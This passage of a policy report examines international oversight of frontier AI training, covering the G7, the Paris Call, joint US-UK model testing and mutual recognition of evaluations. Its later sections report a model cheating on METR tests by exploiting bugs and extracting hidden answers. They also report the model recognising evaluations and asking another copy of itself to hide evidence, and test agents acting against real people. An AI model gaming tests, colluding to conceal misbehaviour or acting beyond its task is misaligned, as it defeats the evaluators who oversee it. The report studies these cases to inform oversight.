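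The G7's digital ministers met online on October 20, and France issued a chair's statement, the host's summary of a meeting, which the other governments do not have to approve line by line. The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage of development, including before a model goes on the market. They considered a "coordinated and convergent" approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. They also favoured using existing bodies, including the OECD, the main standards organisations and the international network of AI institutes. 春夏冬 gives a detailed account of the statement's Japanese translation.

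A new high-level group is only one of several options. The G7 already has four groups that deal with parts of the subject: a digital working group, a cybersecurity working group, a group of financial cyber experts and a group of diplomats. The new group would help them coordinate, especially in a fast-moving emergency.

*G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*, a report by the Japanese agency Jiji Press, was more positive and said the ministers had agreed to consider common methods of assessing risk. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, was less satisfied. According to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relays a report by Politico Europe, she told the French Senate that she had sought commitments to the group at ministerial meetings in September and October without success. She said the United States was not ready to join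 a statement with the other six countries, wanted to follow its own approach, and asked them to wait for the results of its assessment.

An anonymous White House official told Politico that the French proposal was vaguely defined and could create unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brings American officials and companies together. The complaint about vagueness has some merit. Le Hénanff described a group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents, but in the chair's statement its purpose is to coordinate four existing channels. Unlike coordination, which mainly requires meetings, testing requires engineers, computing power and access to the models.

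The objection to bureaucracy is harder to assess, because France had not settled how large the group would be or what it could demand. Either version would have been much less burdensome than a common training requirement, because neither would have made developers change how they train models. If the American government would not accept such a group, it is unlikely to accept a duty to pause training runs, at least until it finishes its own assessment. France planned to resume the talks in December, but it is unclear whether they took place.

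### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

On November 9, President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The resulting declaration did not need the agreement of all G7 members. Several American companies signed it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

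Official pages disagree about who endorsed the Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated November 9, lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies and four civil-society organisations. According to the Canadian page, the declaration remains open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on November 10, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, for a total of nine governments. It lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Japanese company Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, which may be a mistake or a change of mind.

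The text also differs between versions. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, as does the Dutch version, but the Canadian version omits the word. This has little practical effect, because the passage only describes what the participants discussed and imposes no duty. It would matter more if a government later cited the Call as evidence that it had agreed to inspections.

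The table uses the Finnish list for the September call and the Dutch list for the Paris Call. A dash means the member was not on the list at that date.

| G7 participant | September call (list of September 21) | Paris Call (list of November 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| France | — | Signed |
| Germany | Signed | — |
| Italy | — | — |
| Japan | — | Signed |
| United Kingdom | — | Signed |
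| United States | — | — |
| European Commission | Signed | — |

Only Canada signed both. A group of everyone who signed at least one would include five of the G7 countries and the European Commission, but not the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

The Paris Call deals with training more directly than any other text in this section. Developers promise to put in place fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down any model operations "within their control", including "training and internal use". The text gives restrictions, pauses and shutdowns as examples. The promise covers the internal models that a place-of-sale rule might miss.

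The text commits developers to having a mechanism but does not say when they must use it, how quickly it must work or whether anyone outside the company may order its use. A developer might comply by restricting what a model can do while letting the run continue. The phrase "within their control" also excludes stolen or downloaded copies. OpenAI could have stopped its tests before the July accident, but its staff let them continue after the June alert. A shutdown mechanism would not have helped unless someone had been required to use it after such an alert.

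Other promises in the Call are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way consistent with their existing arrangements. They "recognize the importance" of monitoring new abilities in real time and attacking their own models to find faults, but do not commit to doing either. The signatories see value in sharing information about incidents and in exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Governments do commit to giving whistleblowers secure channels, which could expose a problem during training that no outside test would find.

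In the strongest sentence, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities" throughout a model's life, with independent evaluation. But Britain and Canada have no binding standard for frontier training, so developers there have little to comply with for now. If the two countries adopted one, the companies that signed would find it awkward to oppose independent checks during training.

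Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Call lacks enforcement power, and that the signatories agreed on no shared limits for risk. The criticism is fair because a company that breaks its promises faces no penalty, and nobody is responsible for checking whether it has. The Call may still be useful to drafters because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have accepted in writing that safety measures should apply during training and internal use. Google, Meta and xAI have not accepted this through the Call.

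### Giving a voluntary code legal force

Governments could enforce a voluntary code by buying only from companies that follow it. The purchasing contract would require the supplier to meet the code, and a supplier that failed to do so could lose the contract or owe damages. This needs no new criminal or regulatory law. The contract would have to cover all the supplier's frontier training runs, because a condition limited to the model the government buys would miss internal research models.

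In the third section's invented example, oversight of a $1 billion run costs about $108 million, made up of $50 million in extra computing and a six-week delay worth about $58 million. A developer that earned a 20 percent profit on government contracts would need roughly $540 million of them for each run to cover that cost. Few allied governments could offer that much alone, but several might manage it together by using the same clause in their contracts. The clause would need specific tests and an outside auditor, because a contract that requires "appropriate measures" is nearly as hard to enforce as the code.

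A statute could also require developers to follow the code. Canada's Parliament, for example, could apply the Hiroshima code, as it stood on a given date, to every developer above a compute threshold. The fixed date would prevent other G7 governments from changing Canadian law by revising the code, but Canada would have to amend its law to adopt any revisions. The code's wording would be a bigger problem, because a court would struggle to decide whether a developer had paid enough attention to risk, though it can decide whether the developer ran a particular test halfway through training.

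It would be easier to make the report compulsory, because the OECD already has the questions, the website and some experience with the answers. A national law could require developers above the threshold to file a report each year and answer additional questions about training, and could penalize false statements. Smaller firms could continue to report voluntarily. California's SB 53 goes some way in this direction. It requires large developers to explain how they use national and international standards in their safety frameworks, and then to follow those frameworks. A developer that promised in its framework to follow the Hiroshima code would therefore make part of that voluntary code legally binding on itself.

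Under a presumption of compliance, the law imposes a duty, and a company that follows a recognised code counts as having met it unless the regulator proves otherwise. The EU's AI Act gives this status to official European standards once they exist. Until then, developers can rely on the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Companies like this because they know in advance what will satisfy the regulator.

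The Hiroshima framework is not ready for that role. *Bridging frameworks*, a guest article on the OECD's website, describes a comparison that CeSIA made in June 2026. It found that 80 percent of the questions in version 2.0 refer to requirements covered by the AI Act or its Code of Practice, and that 58 percent of those align strongly or partly. Together, these figures imply that about 46 percent of all the questions align, some of them only partly. The article presents the overlap mainly as a way to save work, because a company can reuse evidence prepared for the EU in its OECD report.

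A regulator would need the reverse comparison, which is how many of the law's duties a good report covers. Even if every question in a framework matched an EU rule, the framework could still leave out most of the rules. Regulators would also need the reports to be checked, because a presumption based on unchecked claims would make a careless developer harder to prosecute and so be worse than none. Most allies have no binding duty for a report to satisfy, so they would have to pass a training requirement before a presumption could have any effect.

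## Testing models jointly: the US and UK institutes

Nobody checks what companies report under the Hiroshima code, but Britain and the United States each have a government body whose engineers test frontier models. In late 2024 they jointly tested two American models before release. Allies that wanted to test models during training would probably start with these teams and their methods, although neither body can dictate how a company trains its models.

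### Two institutes and their changing names

The US and UK governments each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. UK AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that works with developers and other governments "to affect how AI is developed". It cannot approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out. The institute's researchers remove many of a model's usual restrictions, set it hard tasks such as finding software flaws, and tell the developer what they learn.

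The American institute began under an executive order from President Biden, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. President Trump revoked Biden's AI directives in his first week back in office but kept the institute. On June 3, 2025, his commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists its new tasks, including making voluntary agreements with developers, testing models for national security risks, and guarding against what the administration sees as regulatory overreach by foreign governments. That last task fits badly with a shared training requirement, since American officials might well call an ally's binding rule on American developers overreach.

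In late September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

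### The memorandum of April 2024

On April 1, 2024, the US and UK governments signed a memorandum of understanding. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, jointly test at least one publicly accessible model, collaborate on research, explore exchanging staff and share information. The governments also intended to work with others on standards for both developing and testing frontier models.

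These were non-binding intentions, and both governments that signed have since left office. The institutes would share information only as far as national laws and contracts allowed, so a contract with a company could stop one institute from telling the other what it had found.

Before Anthropic released the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the UK institute tested a near-final model and shared its results with the US institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, infers that the testers had only shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. This is a guess, but the concern behind it is reasonable, because testers who cannot get past a model's refusals may miss dangerous abilities that users later bring out.

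### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Later that year the institutes went further than the memorandum had asked and jointly tested two unreleased models: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, and OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. The institutes had what they called a limited period of access to each model, and they gave the developer their initial findings before release. Each institute ran its own tests, but they worked together on methods and on interpreting the results.

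In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software gave it a task and tools such as a command line (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The model proposed an action, the software carried it out in an isolated environment and returned the result, and the cycle repeated until the model finished or reached the step limit. Before the full tests, staff tried the software on practice tasks and fixed faults that might have made the model look weaker than it was.

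The table draws on NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and on the o1 technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The figures in brackets are for the best comparison model the institutes tested.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking tasks | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
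| UK: "apprentice" hacking tasks | 36% (29%) | 46% or 36%, depending on the document (46%) |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |
| Safeguards against misuse | Both institutes got around them | Outside the joint test |

The American institute also tested Claude on biology. The model did worse than human experts on most of the multiple-choice questions, but with software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute kept its biology findings for both models private. Withholding them may have been wise, but a parliament in a third country could not base a law on results it had not seen.

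The institutes warned against reading the results as a sign that either model was safe or fit for release. They had covered a few areas in a short time and had spent much less on each task than a person would be paid to do it, so a determined user might get better results from the models. The version of o1 they tested also lacked some of its planned safeguards and made errors when using tools, which the testers had to work around.

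NIST published the results four weeks after Anthropic released its model and 13 days after OpenAI released o1. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), dated the day of the release, mentions the institutes' tests but omits the findings.

### How the score depends on the tester

A training requirement could use tests like these to decide when a run must pause, but the limit would be hard to set because a model's score depends on how many attempts it gets. The American institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking tasks. The model solved 45 percent of the tasks at least once, but its average success rate on a single attempt was 35 percent. A hypothetical law that paused training at 40 percent would therefore have stopped o1 if it allowed ten attempts per task, but not if it allowed only one.

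The number of tasks also matters. Under the institutes' formula, the 45 percent score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which indicates how much the score might change with a different sample of tasks. That is more than the 5 points by which the score exceeds the hypothetical limit. Halving the error would take about 160 tasks.

Some of the comparison scores also shifted between the two tests. Claude scored 57 percent at improving machine-learning models in the first test. It was also a comparison model in the second test, where the best comparison model scored only 49 percent on this kind of task. The institutes did not run every comparison model on every set of tasks, so they may have left Claude out of this set. If they included it, its score fell by at least eight points between tests published a month apart.

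NIST's summary and the technical report also give different scores for o1 on the British "apprentice" tasks (36 and 46 percent, respectively), and one is presumably a mistake. If two governments put such a test into law, they would have to agree on the tasks, the number of attempts, the testing software and the scoring. Otherwise, one might pause a training run that the other allowed to continue.

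### Joint testing since 2024

The o1 report appears to be the two institutes' last joint report on testing a model before its release. Both have kept working with the companies. OpenAI describes collaborations that included security tests of its products and attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse, but this does not mean that the institutes tested together. In 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI also agreed to pre-release testing by the American and British bodies, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

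Britain's access to the models depended partly on Washington. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which came out on September 1, 2026. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to that model. Later that month, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the purpose was to make sure American systems were secure first.

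In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI had access to the latest models and was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The 2024 memorandum did little to secure access, since it covers cooperation between the two institutes and gives neither a right to see a company's model.

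The US government also kept its testing framework secret, as planned, after finalising it in August 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Government testing can also cause accidents. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests while it restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. On October 1 it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. If the law had required a British hacking test halfway through every training run, developers might have waited weeks for one.

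### The international network

Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

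The network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, was mostly about method. According to NIST, members tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and recorded what they did so they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. The American institute also built its hacking tests of o1 on Inspect, so some of the shared infrastructure the memorandum called for was used.

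Britain, Japan and Singapore led the next two exercises. In February 2025, members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). This matters to allies because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Japanese or French.

The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the July 2025 exercise, which tested agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The EU therefore has a regulator with both binding powers and experience of testing with allies.

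The United States is still a member of the network, but neither the Australian government's list of participants for February nor UK AISI's list for July includes it. Nine members went ahead without it. They can evidently develop methods on their own, but they would still need access to American developers' unfinished models to use those methods on a frontier training run.

In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers choosing tests, bringing out a model's full abilities, keeping records, and using settings and scoring rules that make results comparable. Following it should reduce discrepancies like those that appeared in 2024. But the guidance is for outside evaluators and places no duty on developers. The network plans to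 work on testing agents next.

### Whether joint testing can lead to a common requirement

Joint testing by itself is a poor substitute for a club standard. Companies give the institutes access by agreement and can legally refuse. Neither institute can order a change in training, whatever it finds. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to work out first which results would change the next step, but in 2024 no result would have obliged Anthropic or OpenAI to do anything.

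Tests just before release also come too late for a training requirement. By then the developer has chosen its rewards, its monitoring and when to test the model. After a bad result, the developer may delay the release or add filters, but the model already exists and staff may be using it. A model built only for internal use, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, may never undergo such a test.

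The best reply is that shared methods and trust have to come before binding rules. A law cannot sensibly pause training at a given score while testers disagree about how to measure that score. The memorandum led to a joint test in under seven months, much faster than most treaties, and companies may show more to visiting engineers than to a regulator who can fine them. The testers may also be turning to earlier stages. In October 2026 AISI published technical guidance on gaps that appear during training and evaluation, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026).

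This reply is convincing about pass marks but weaker about access. Governments can require developers to keep records and let testers examine saved copies of an unfinished model without first agreeing on a score. They could legislate for access now and add limits later, once the institutes had compared their methods on real training runs. Also, after more than two years of cooperation, trust between engineers did not stop the White House from asking companies to withhold models from British testers.

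### What would show that cooperation had changed training

The institutes could show that their tests affected training by keeping a dated record of the developer's plan before the test, the results on a copy of the model saved partway through the run, and whatever the developer changed afterwards. Suppose British testers found that a copy saved at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP often hid files from its overseers, and American testers confirmed it. Suppose the developer then corrected a reward that had encouraged this, and a copy saved at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP did it much less often. That would be good evidence that the institutes' tests had affected training, especially if the developer's own tests had missed the behaviour. If the developer had found it independently, it might have made the same change anyway.

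Fixing a security flaw in a finished product is useful but would not show this, and neither would a company's statement that it found the testers helpful. Comparing developers that let the institutes test their models with developers that don't would also be weak evidence, since more careful companies may be more likely to allow testing.

Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods while withholding dangerous material, such as test questions about weapons. The US and UK institutes could follow the same principle and publish the dates, the kind of fault and the developer's response, though the US institute would first have to start publishing again.

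## Getting one country's evaluation accepted in another

Britain and the United States have tested models together, but neither has to accept the other's findings in place of its own. Mutual recognition, introduced in the first section, would require them to. Governments already use it for telephones, medicines and aircraft, with mixed results.

### What exactly a country accepts

Suppose Japan requires a hacking test halfway through pre-training and pauses any run in which the model scores above 40 percent. If Japan accepts Canadian test results, a Canadian team runs Japan's test and reports the score, and Japanese officials decide what to do about it. If Japan accepts Canadian certificates, the Canadian team also decides whether the model meets the Japanese limit. If Japan accepts Canada's rules as equivalent, the model only has to satisfy Canadian law, which may not require a hacking test.

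Governments rarely go as far as accepting each other's rules. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, found only two examples for goods: the EU, and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, under which a product that is legal to sell in one country is legal to sell in the other, apart from a list of exceptions. Both depend on unusually close economic ties and shared political institutions.

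The study counts more than 130 agreements of a more modest type. Under these, the importing country keeps all its own rules and agrees only that certain foreign bodies are competent to check products against them.

### The steps of an agreement

The European Community and United States' *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) shows how such a treaty works. (The European Community was the EU's predecessor.)

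| Step | In the 1998 agreement | For a test during training |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the scope | Annexes list the laws and products, sector by sector | Which models, dangers and points in training |
| Accredit the testers | Each side proposes its own testers; the other normally has 60 days to confirm or object | Who may test, and with what access to the unfinished model |
| Fix methods and reports | Testers apply the importing side's rules; regulators agree what drug and device reports must contain | Tasks, number of attempts, software and scoring |
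| Audit each other | Each side monitors its own testers, with joint audits if both agree | Repeat tests on the same saved copy |
| Accept results | No further testing of telecoms products; regulators "normally" endorse drug inspection reports | Whether to accept the score or the verdict |
| Keep a right to suspend | A challenged tester generally loses recognition if two committees in turn fail to settle the matter within ten days each | How quickly a country can stop relying on a tester |

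Article 15 lets a regulator take a dangerous product off the market immediately, regardless of what the committees are doing, and explain its decision within 15 days. Allies would want the same power to halt a training run.

Other deadlines in the agreement are too long for AI. An authority has 60 days to send a report on a factory that already makes an approved drug, and 60 days is over 40 percent of a 20-week training run. A telephone certificate also covers every identical telephone, but a model keeps changing as it trains, so recognition of a test result would have to expire at the next test point.

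### Why most of the 1998 agreement failed

The agreement covered six sectors. Correia de Brito and colleagues report that by 2016 it was working in only two, telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another). Those two sectors accounted for about a fifth of the trade that the negotiators had expected to cover.

The annex on electrical safety failed because the regulators did not trust each other's paperwork. The American workplace safety agency, OSHA, received applications from 15 EU countries, largely in languages other than English, and rejected several for that reason or because they were incomplete. It insisted on visiting European laboratories, although the annex required it to rely on European authorities for such visits, and in October 2000 it began charging a fee. The EU already thought the deal was unbalanced, because American manufacturers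 could certify their own products as meeting European rules.

For medical devices, the two sides disagreed about how much risk to patients was acceptable and how much it was worth spending to reduce it. They extended the trial period by two years, then gave up in 2003. The drug annex included two different definitions of good manufacturing practice, one from each side, with a note that the sides would revisit them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) believed it had to study every member state's laws and practices, and complained that it lacked the money to do so.

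Recreational boats were simpler, and the annex covering them worked from 2000 until 2006. The EU then added rules on noise and emissions, but the annex covered only safety.

Recognition worked better in telecoms because manufacturers around the world were increasingly following the same international standards. But the EU soon let them declare their own compliance, which made outside testers less important. Correia de Brito and colleagues conclude that recognition is feasible in lightly regulated markets, where companies need it least. If frontier training were under a strict requirement, recognition would probably work more as it has for medicines than as it has for telecoms.

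Trade officials had also made promises that independent safety agencies had to keep. In 2004 the European Commission decided that such agreements were not worth negotiating unless the two sides had first aligned their rules. That year the EU and the United States easily agreed to recognize each other's approvals of ship equipment, because both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organisation. Allies would therefore do well to write the common requirement first and include the people who will run the tests in the negotiations.

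### How drug inspections finally succeeded

The drug annex was eventually revived. In June 2017 the European Commission confirmed that the FDA inspected factories to a standard equivalent to the EU's. Recognition took effect on November 1 with the eight member states whose inspectorates the FDA had approved, according to EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* (2017). The FDA had never recognized another country's inspectorate before. On July 11, 2019, it recognized Slovakia's, the last of the 28 member states' inspectorates. The assessments had taken five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* (2019).

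The 1998 annex had also provided for a list of approved inspectorates, but the regulators never completed the joint work needed to produce one. This time the FDA assessed each inspectorate and began relying on those that passed, without waiting for the rest. A 2012 American law also gave it a clearer legal basis by expressly allowing it to recognize foreign inspections. *US and EU Fully Implement Mutual Agreement on GMP Inspections* (Brennan, 2019) reports that companies could then stop retesting American-made medicines when they arrived in Europe.

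The agreement covers inspections of factories that make certain human medicines. Each side still decides whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell. Allies could start the same way with AI, by accepting each other's inspections of how a developer isolates its models, monitors them and keeps records, while each country still judged the models itself. They could also begin with the two or three institutes that were ready. Assessing a few institutes should take much less than five years, but the assessors would have to return often because the tests change quickly.

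### What the 737 MAX did to trust in aviation

Aviation regulators accept one another's certificates as well as inspections. The authority in the country where an aircraft is designed certifies it, and foreign authorities then validate the certificate by checking selected features instead of repeating all the work. An agreement between the EU and the United States has governed this process between them since 2011.

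The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and its European counterpart, EASA, approved it soon afterwards. A single faulty sensor could make the aircraft's new flight software, MCAS, repeatedly push the nose down. MCAS contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, so by relying on the FAA, EASA had also relied on Boeing.

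After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, and the EU on March 12, without waiting for the FAA, which grounded it on March 13. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020. EASA did its own review and test flights before clearing it in January 2021. That month, EASA's director told the European Parliament that the agency would examine American aircraft more independently in future. China waited until December 2021. The agreement between the EU and the United States remained in force, but European regulators were less willing to accept American findings without checking them.

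A similar chain of reliance could easily form in AI if a British regulator accepted an American tester's report that relied on the developer's own logs. Each report should therefore state which facts the tester checked and which it took from the developer.

### Whether the AI Act lets foreign evaluators in

The European Commission's *Article 39*, the official text of that part of the AI Act as amended to July 2026, appears to offer foreign evaluators a way to have their work accepted in the EU. It allows testing bodies from outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies, the organisations that certify products under EU law. Their country must have an agreement with the EU, and they must meet the same requirements as European bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

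But Article 39 almost certainly does not reach general-purpose models. It belongs to the chapter on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, while general-purpose models have a separate chapter. The Act's definition of conformity assessment, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*, covers only the requirements for high-risk systems. A frontier developer does not need a notified body's certificate for its model, so a foreign body would have no certificate to issue. If another company built the model into a high-risk system, a foreign body might assess that system, but it would not evaluate how the developer had trained the model.

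There are weaker alternatives. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, and it might be able to choose some from allied institutes. A developer could also submit a foreign evaluation as evidence that it had followed the Code of Practice. Neither option would oblige the Commission to accept the result.

A binding duty would need new EU law or a treaty. The EU and the United States could build on their 1998 agreement, which lets them add a sector by exchanging letters. But in 2004 the Commission wanted no more sectors added, and the European industry association Orgalim (2023) was still asking for an agreement on machinery and electrical equipment. The United States also has no binding federal training requirement for a European tester to apply.

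### One set of test runs, three results

Even with a treaty, two regulators could interpret the same test differently. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

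The model often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test software or using methods the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The time horizon estimate depends heavily on how the tester scores these attempts.

| How the tester scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
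|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds three times without cheating, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30 percent if the tester counts cheating as failure, 50 percent (three out of six) if the tester leaves out the cheating attempts, and 70 percent if the tester counts cheating as success. The tester's choice therefore determines whether the model counts as able to do tasks of this length at least half the time.

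Suppose Britain and Canada have the same law, which pauses training when a model's estimated time horizon exceeds 50 hours. Both regulators follow it without favouring the developer, but they treat cheating differently. The British regulator counts cheating as failure, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task. It estimates 11.3 hours, and even the top of the interval is below the limit, so training continues. The Canadian regulator excludes attempts in which the model cheated, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. It estimates 71 hours and orders a pause.

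A third regulator could reasonably count cheating as success. If the law is meant to catch models that can get around restrictions, a model that breaks into the test software to find the answer has shown that it can.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which were already scarce. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR still believes the model is not far ahead of its rivals in software and research tasks, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI supplied. A foreign regulator that accepted this conclusion would be relying on OpenAI as well as METR.

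Allies could set the scoring rule in advance, but they would also have to set the wording of the tasks, since METR thinks wording and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. They would need a rule for uncertainty too. If the law paused training only when the whole interval was above 50 hours, both regulators would let training continue.

Regulators may do better to recognize the test runs than the score. The tester would send every regulator the full record of each attempt and mark the attempts that looked like cheating, so each regulator could work out all three figures. Regulators would not need to run the model again, so the developer would still avoid most of the cost and delay of repeat tests. But two regulators might still reach opposite decisions, and they would have to judge which attempts were cheating.

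### Shopping for the most lenient tester

A developer that can choose its tester has a reason to choose a lenient one. Under the 1998 annex on medical devices, American testing bodies sent their reports to a European notified body "of the manufacturer's choice". The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from TACD, a coalition of consumer groups, warned that looser oversight would help industry evade regulation, and opposed handing public duties to private bodies abroad.

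Developers can benefit from shopping among testers even if every tester is honest. If three testers each had a 20 percent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their errors were independent, a developer that could try all three and submit only the best result would have about a 49 percent chance of getting the model passed.

Regulators could prevent this by choosing the tester themselves, perhaps at random, and by making developers register each official test before it starts. Every member would then receive every result, including failures. The 1998 agreement also has a useful rule that neither side has to accept results from a third country just because the other side does. Without such a rule, if one member accepted results from a lenient outside partner's testers, every other member could have to accept them too.

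Few organisations can test a frontier model, which limits the remedy. A lottery among three of them does little if two already work for the developer, and registration would not reveal private practice runs. Developers might also choose to train in the country whose state institute is least demanding. If institutes regularly repeated one another's tests on the same saved copies of a model, they could at least learn which of them was consistently more lenient.

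### Results that the tester cannot share

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR had tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same terms. METR says both sides understood the GPT-5.6 Sol review as a check for confidential information, and that it did not change any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A foreign regulator with only the published report would not know whether anything was missing.

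Allied laws could override any contract term that stops an accredited tester from reporting to a member's regulator. Allies could also adopt a confidentiality rule like Article 17 of the 1998 agreement, which lets the two governments exchange trade secrets as long as they keep them from the public.

Such a law would not open classified material such as the American testing framework, and allies cannot verify a score if they don't know what the test measured. But every additional reader makes it more likely that a security flaw or a test question about weapons will leak. Foreign inspectors could read the most dangerous parts at the tester's offices and take away only notes on the method and scoring. If a government refused even that, its partners should be free to run their own test.

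### Models that behave differently under test

A tester can follow every agreed step and still get a false result if the model recognizes the test and behaves better than usual. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

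METR found it somewhat reassuring that so much of this misbehaviour was easy to see, since it suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A regulator that compared only the number of faults would worry less about the later model.

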